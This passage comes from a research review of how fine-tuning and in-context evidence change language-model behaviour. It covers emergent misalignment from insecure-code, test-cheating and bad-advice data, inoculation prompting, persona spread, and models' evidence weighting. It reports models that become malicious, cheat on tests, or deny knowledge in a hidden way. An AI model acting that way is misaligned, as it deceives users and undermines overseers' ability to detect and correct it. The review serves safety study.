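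This is close to Bayes' rule, with characters as the hypotheses. Suppose a helpful character would write insecure code by mistake in one task out of 100, and a malicious one would do so deliberately in 50. Each example of unrequested insecure code then favours "malicious" by 50 to 1. If the user had instead asked for insecure code to use in a security lesson, both characters would probably write it, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1 and the code would not be evidence of malice. Betley and colleagues found that models did stay aligned when the training requests gave an educational reason for the insecure code.

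In practice, fine-tuning takes many more examples than the four that this calculation needs to overturn odds of a million to one in favour of a helpful character. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. Training once on 1% of the examples (59) had little effect. Training on 5% (295) had about as much effect as the full set. If 295 examples were just enough to overturn odds of a million to one, each would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

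Paulo and colleagues also repeated small sets of examples until the number of training steps matched that of the full set. The 59 examples they had estimated to be most influential now produced most of the misalignment, while the 59 least influential produced hardly any. A Bayesian learner would gain nothing from seeing the same example again, so the result better fits the picture of many small pushes.

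It also shows that the examples had unequal influence. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Scoring the examples for harmfulness with a classifier captured only part of this difference. The ranking also depended on the model, since influence scores computed for one model worked less well when Paulo and colleagues used them to filter data for another.

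### The same answers under a different request

Because the request matters, two groups of researchers developed inoculation prompting, a training method in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it later. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

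They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on a stated test, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment in later conversations without the instruction. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

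The content of the instruction matters. In the insecure-code setting, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as telling the model directly to speak Spanish. The same approach had a weaker effect with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

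Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by what an answer implies about the Assistant, since doing something on request is consistent with being helpful. Tan and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation: the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model. Choices that a reward model already predicted had little effect on it for a similar reason. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings and found that instructions which drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterwards, as Tan and colleagues' explanation predicts. The two explanations are compatible, because how surprising an answer is depends on how the model predicts a character will respond to the request.

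Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with other instructions, including an innocuous one about writing code. A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports the same for inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 tested under several ordinary instructions. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make the remaining misalignment worse. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating with an inoculating instruction, and under that instruction 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they mixed in ordinary examples without the instruction, the rate under the instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction did not rise, because the ordinary examples had taught the model to associate misbehavior with the inoculating instruction.

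### How far the account goes

Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, with examples as evidence and characters as hypotheses. One of their reasons is an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a text in which a user is about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid, and had it continue the user's words. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before fine-tuning, the same model typically gave each result about the same chance. If fine-tuning had only supplied evidence about the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have changed the model's expectations about the user's coin flip.

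Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything important about a system's behaviour. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies, or it might learn to switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user is deceived either way, but in the second case no character is dishonest, so nobody could find the deception by studying the characters. Marks and colleagues think their account has been useful so far but could become much less so as developers do more training after pre-training.

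Other work supports the idea that character traits spread. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about human characters can pass their traits to the Assistant, even though the stories aren't directly about the Assistant. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), how often a trained character appears outside the training topic often has a regular relationship to how frequently it appears within it. The spread was stronger when training changed only the early layers than when it changed only deeper ones.

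But emergent misalignment is also fragile. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote requests for advice in the training data as coding tasks, and vice versa, while keeping the content the same, and misalignment dropped significantly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. A learner that weighed only what an answer implies about a character would not react so strongly to format or length.

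Researchers also disagree about how common the phenomenon is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training earlier usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Paulo and colleagues tested models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and all of them became misaligned. The two papers measured misalignment differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

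All of these training effects came from dozens, hundreds or thousands of examples that pushed the model in the same direction. They are good evidence that a tiny share of the data can change a model's behaviour, but not that one objection can. A single objection in fine-tuning data is closer to one of the 59 examples that did little in a single pass.

### An objection made in a conversation

When a user tells a chatbot that it has misunderstood her, its answers usually change at once, because her objection becomes part of the input for the model's next answer. The model's weights don't change, so a different user who starts a new conversation gets the model without her objection. To change the trained objective, developers would have to collect her objection and train on it as one example among many.

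Researchers call learning from the text of a conversation in-context learning. It is also how ICRM, the reward model that people steer with example comparisons, takes in their preferences. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model it as a change in the odds of two hypotheses about how the model should behave. In one of their tests, the model answers yes or no to whether it would make a certain statement. Before the question, it sees up to 128 similar questions with answers that fit a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one. After N examples,

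log-odds of the new personality = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

The number b is the starting log-odds, which is negative if the model initially gives the personality a probability below one half. The number γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how much less each new example adds as examples accumulate. If α is 0, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, as independent observations do under Bayes' rule. If α is 1, a thousand examples change the odds no more than one does, as in the update that put the average loss in the exponent. Bigelow and colleagues found that values between 0 and 1 fit best.

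The table shows the formula with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values picked here to make the arithmetic simple.

| Examples so far | Log-odds | Probability of an answer in the new personality | Factor by which the next example multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 2.72 |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% | 1.18 |
| 25 | −1 | 27% | 1.10 |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 1.09 |
| 49 | 1 | 73% | 1.07 |
| 81 | 3 | 95% | 1.06 |

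The behaviour changes fastest around the 36th example, although by then each example is weaker evidence than the ones before it. The log-odds rise smoothly, but the same small change in log-odds shifts a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. A conversation can therefore seem to have no effect for a long time and then change the model's behaviour quite suddenly.

Bigelow and colleagues can also shift the starting point by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. In the table, a shift of 2 in the log-odds would move the crossover from 36 examples to 16. They fitted the formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the observed crossover points.

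All the examples in these tests pointed the same way, so the tests don't show what one contrary example would do. If the same discount applies to mixed evidence, the formula suggests that, with the values in the table, replacing one of 100 examples with a contrary one would lower the log-odds by 0.2, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.22. Among 10,000 examples, the factor would be only 1.02. Under ordinary Bayesian updating with the same γ, it would be 7.4 in both cases. With the discount, a lone objection would have less effect as a conversation grew, though its effect would shrink more slowly than under a 1/n rule.

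### Do models give evidence the right weight?

Two beliefs can lead to the same prediction but change by different amounts after an objection. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time, but the next toss should change the first person's estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a coin, then added 16 new tosses and calculated how many tosses the old evidence seemed to be worth.

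A record of 64 coin tosses should count as 64 tosses in a model's estimate. When the models were given the full list of results, it counted as between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model and the wording of the question. When they were given only the numbers of heads and tails, the record counted as between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. If a coin has landed heads in 32 of 64 tosses, then 12 heads in 16 new tosses should raise the estimated chance of heads from 50% to about 55%. The estimate rises to about 61% if the old tosses count as only 20, and to about 52% if they count as 151.

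Three models almost ignored 16 new results when these continued the line of old ones, but responded to the same results on a new line. Li and colleagues conclude that the models estimate the weight of their evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. When some of the models wrote out their reasoning and the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. A developer who shortens long conversations to summaries may therefore change how much the user's next objection counts, without changing the model's current answers.

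Realistic evidence gives similar results. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis, one at a time, and asked for its probability after each. They measured the ratio of the change in log-odds that the true outcomes justified to the change the model made, so a ratio below 1 means that the model overreacts. Every model overreacted. The ratios ranged from 0.13 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in between. At 0.13, a model that multiplies the odds by 100 after a result should have multiplied them by only about 1.8.

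Igoe and colleagues got the ratio of 0.89 by rewarding a model for accurate probabilities during training. Another version made the most accurate forecasts overall but had a ratio of only 0.41. As with models of people who press an off switch, being right on average doesn't guarantee the right response to one observation. The order of the results also affected the models' conclusions, which can't happen under Bayes' rule.

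### Bayesian behaviour without a posterior

A close fit to a Bayesian formula does not show how a network arrives at its answers. Some attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. As these occurrences accumulate, accuracy can rise along the same kind of curve as a Bayesian learner's.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model needed more text to settle on the grid than on the ring, and the grid takes more information to describe. A learner that prefers simpler hypotheses would behave this way, but simple copying would not explain it. When the text mixed both arrangements, the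 network's activations represented both at once, in separate directions.

In a further test, they took activations from a run on one arrangement and inserted them into a run on the other. This made the model favour neighbours from the first arrangement, including pairs of words that had never appeared next to each other in the text. Copying alone can't produce the effect on those unseen pairs. But that effect appeared only in later layers, and steering the model towards the unseen pairs was much harder, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues think the model uses copying and inference in parallel.

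The balance between copying and inference would affect how a model responds to an objection. A model can repeat a correction by copying when the same situation recurs, but to apply it to a new situation, the model must infer what the correction was about. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to behaviour averaged over many conversations, which can follow a smooth Bayesian curve even if the model misunderstands a particular user's objection.
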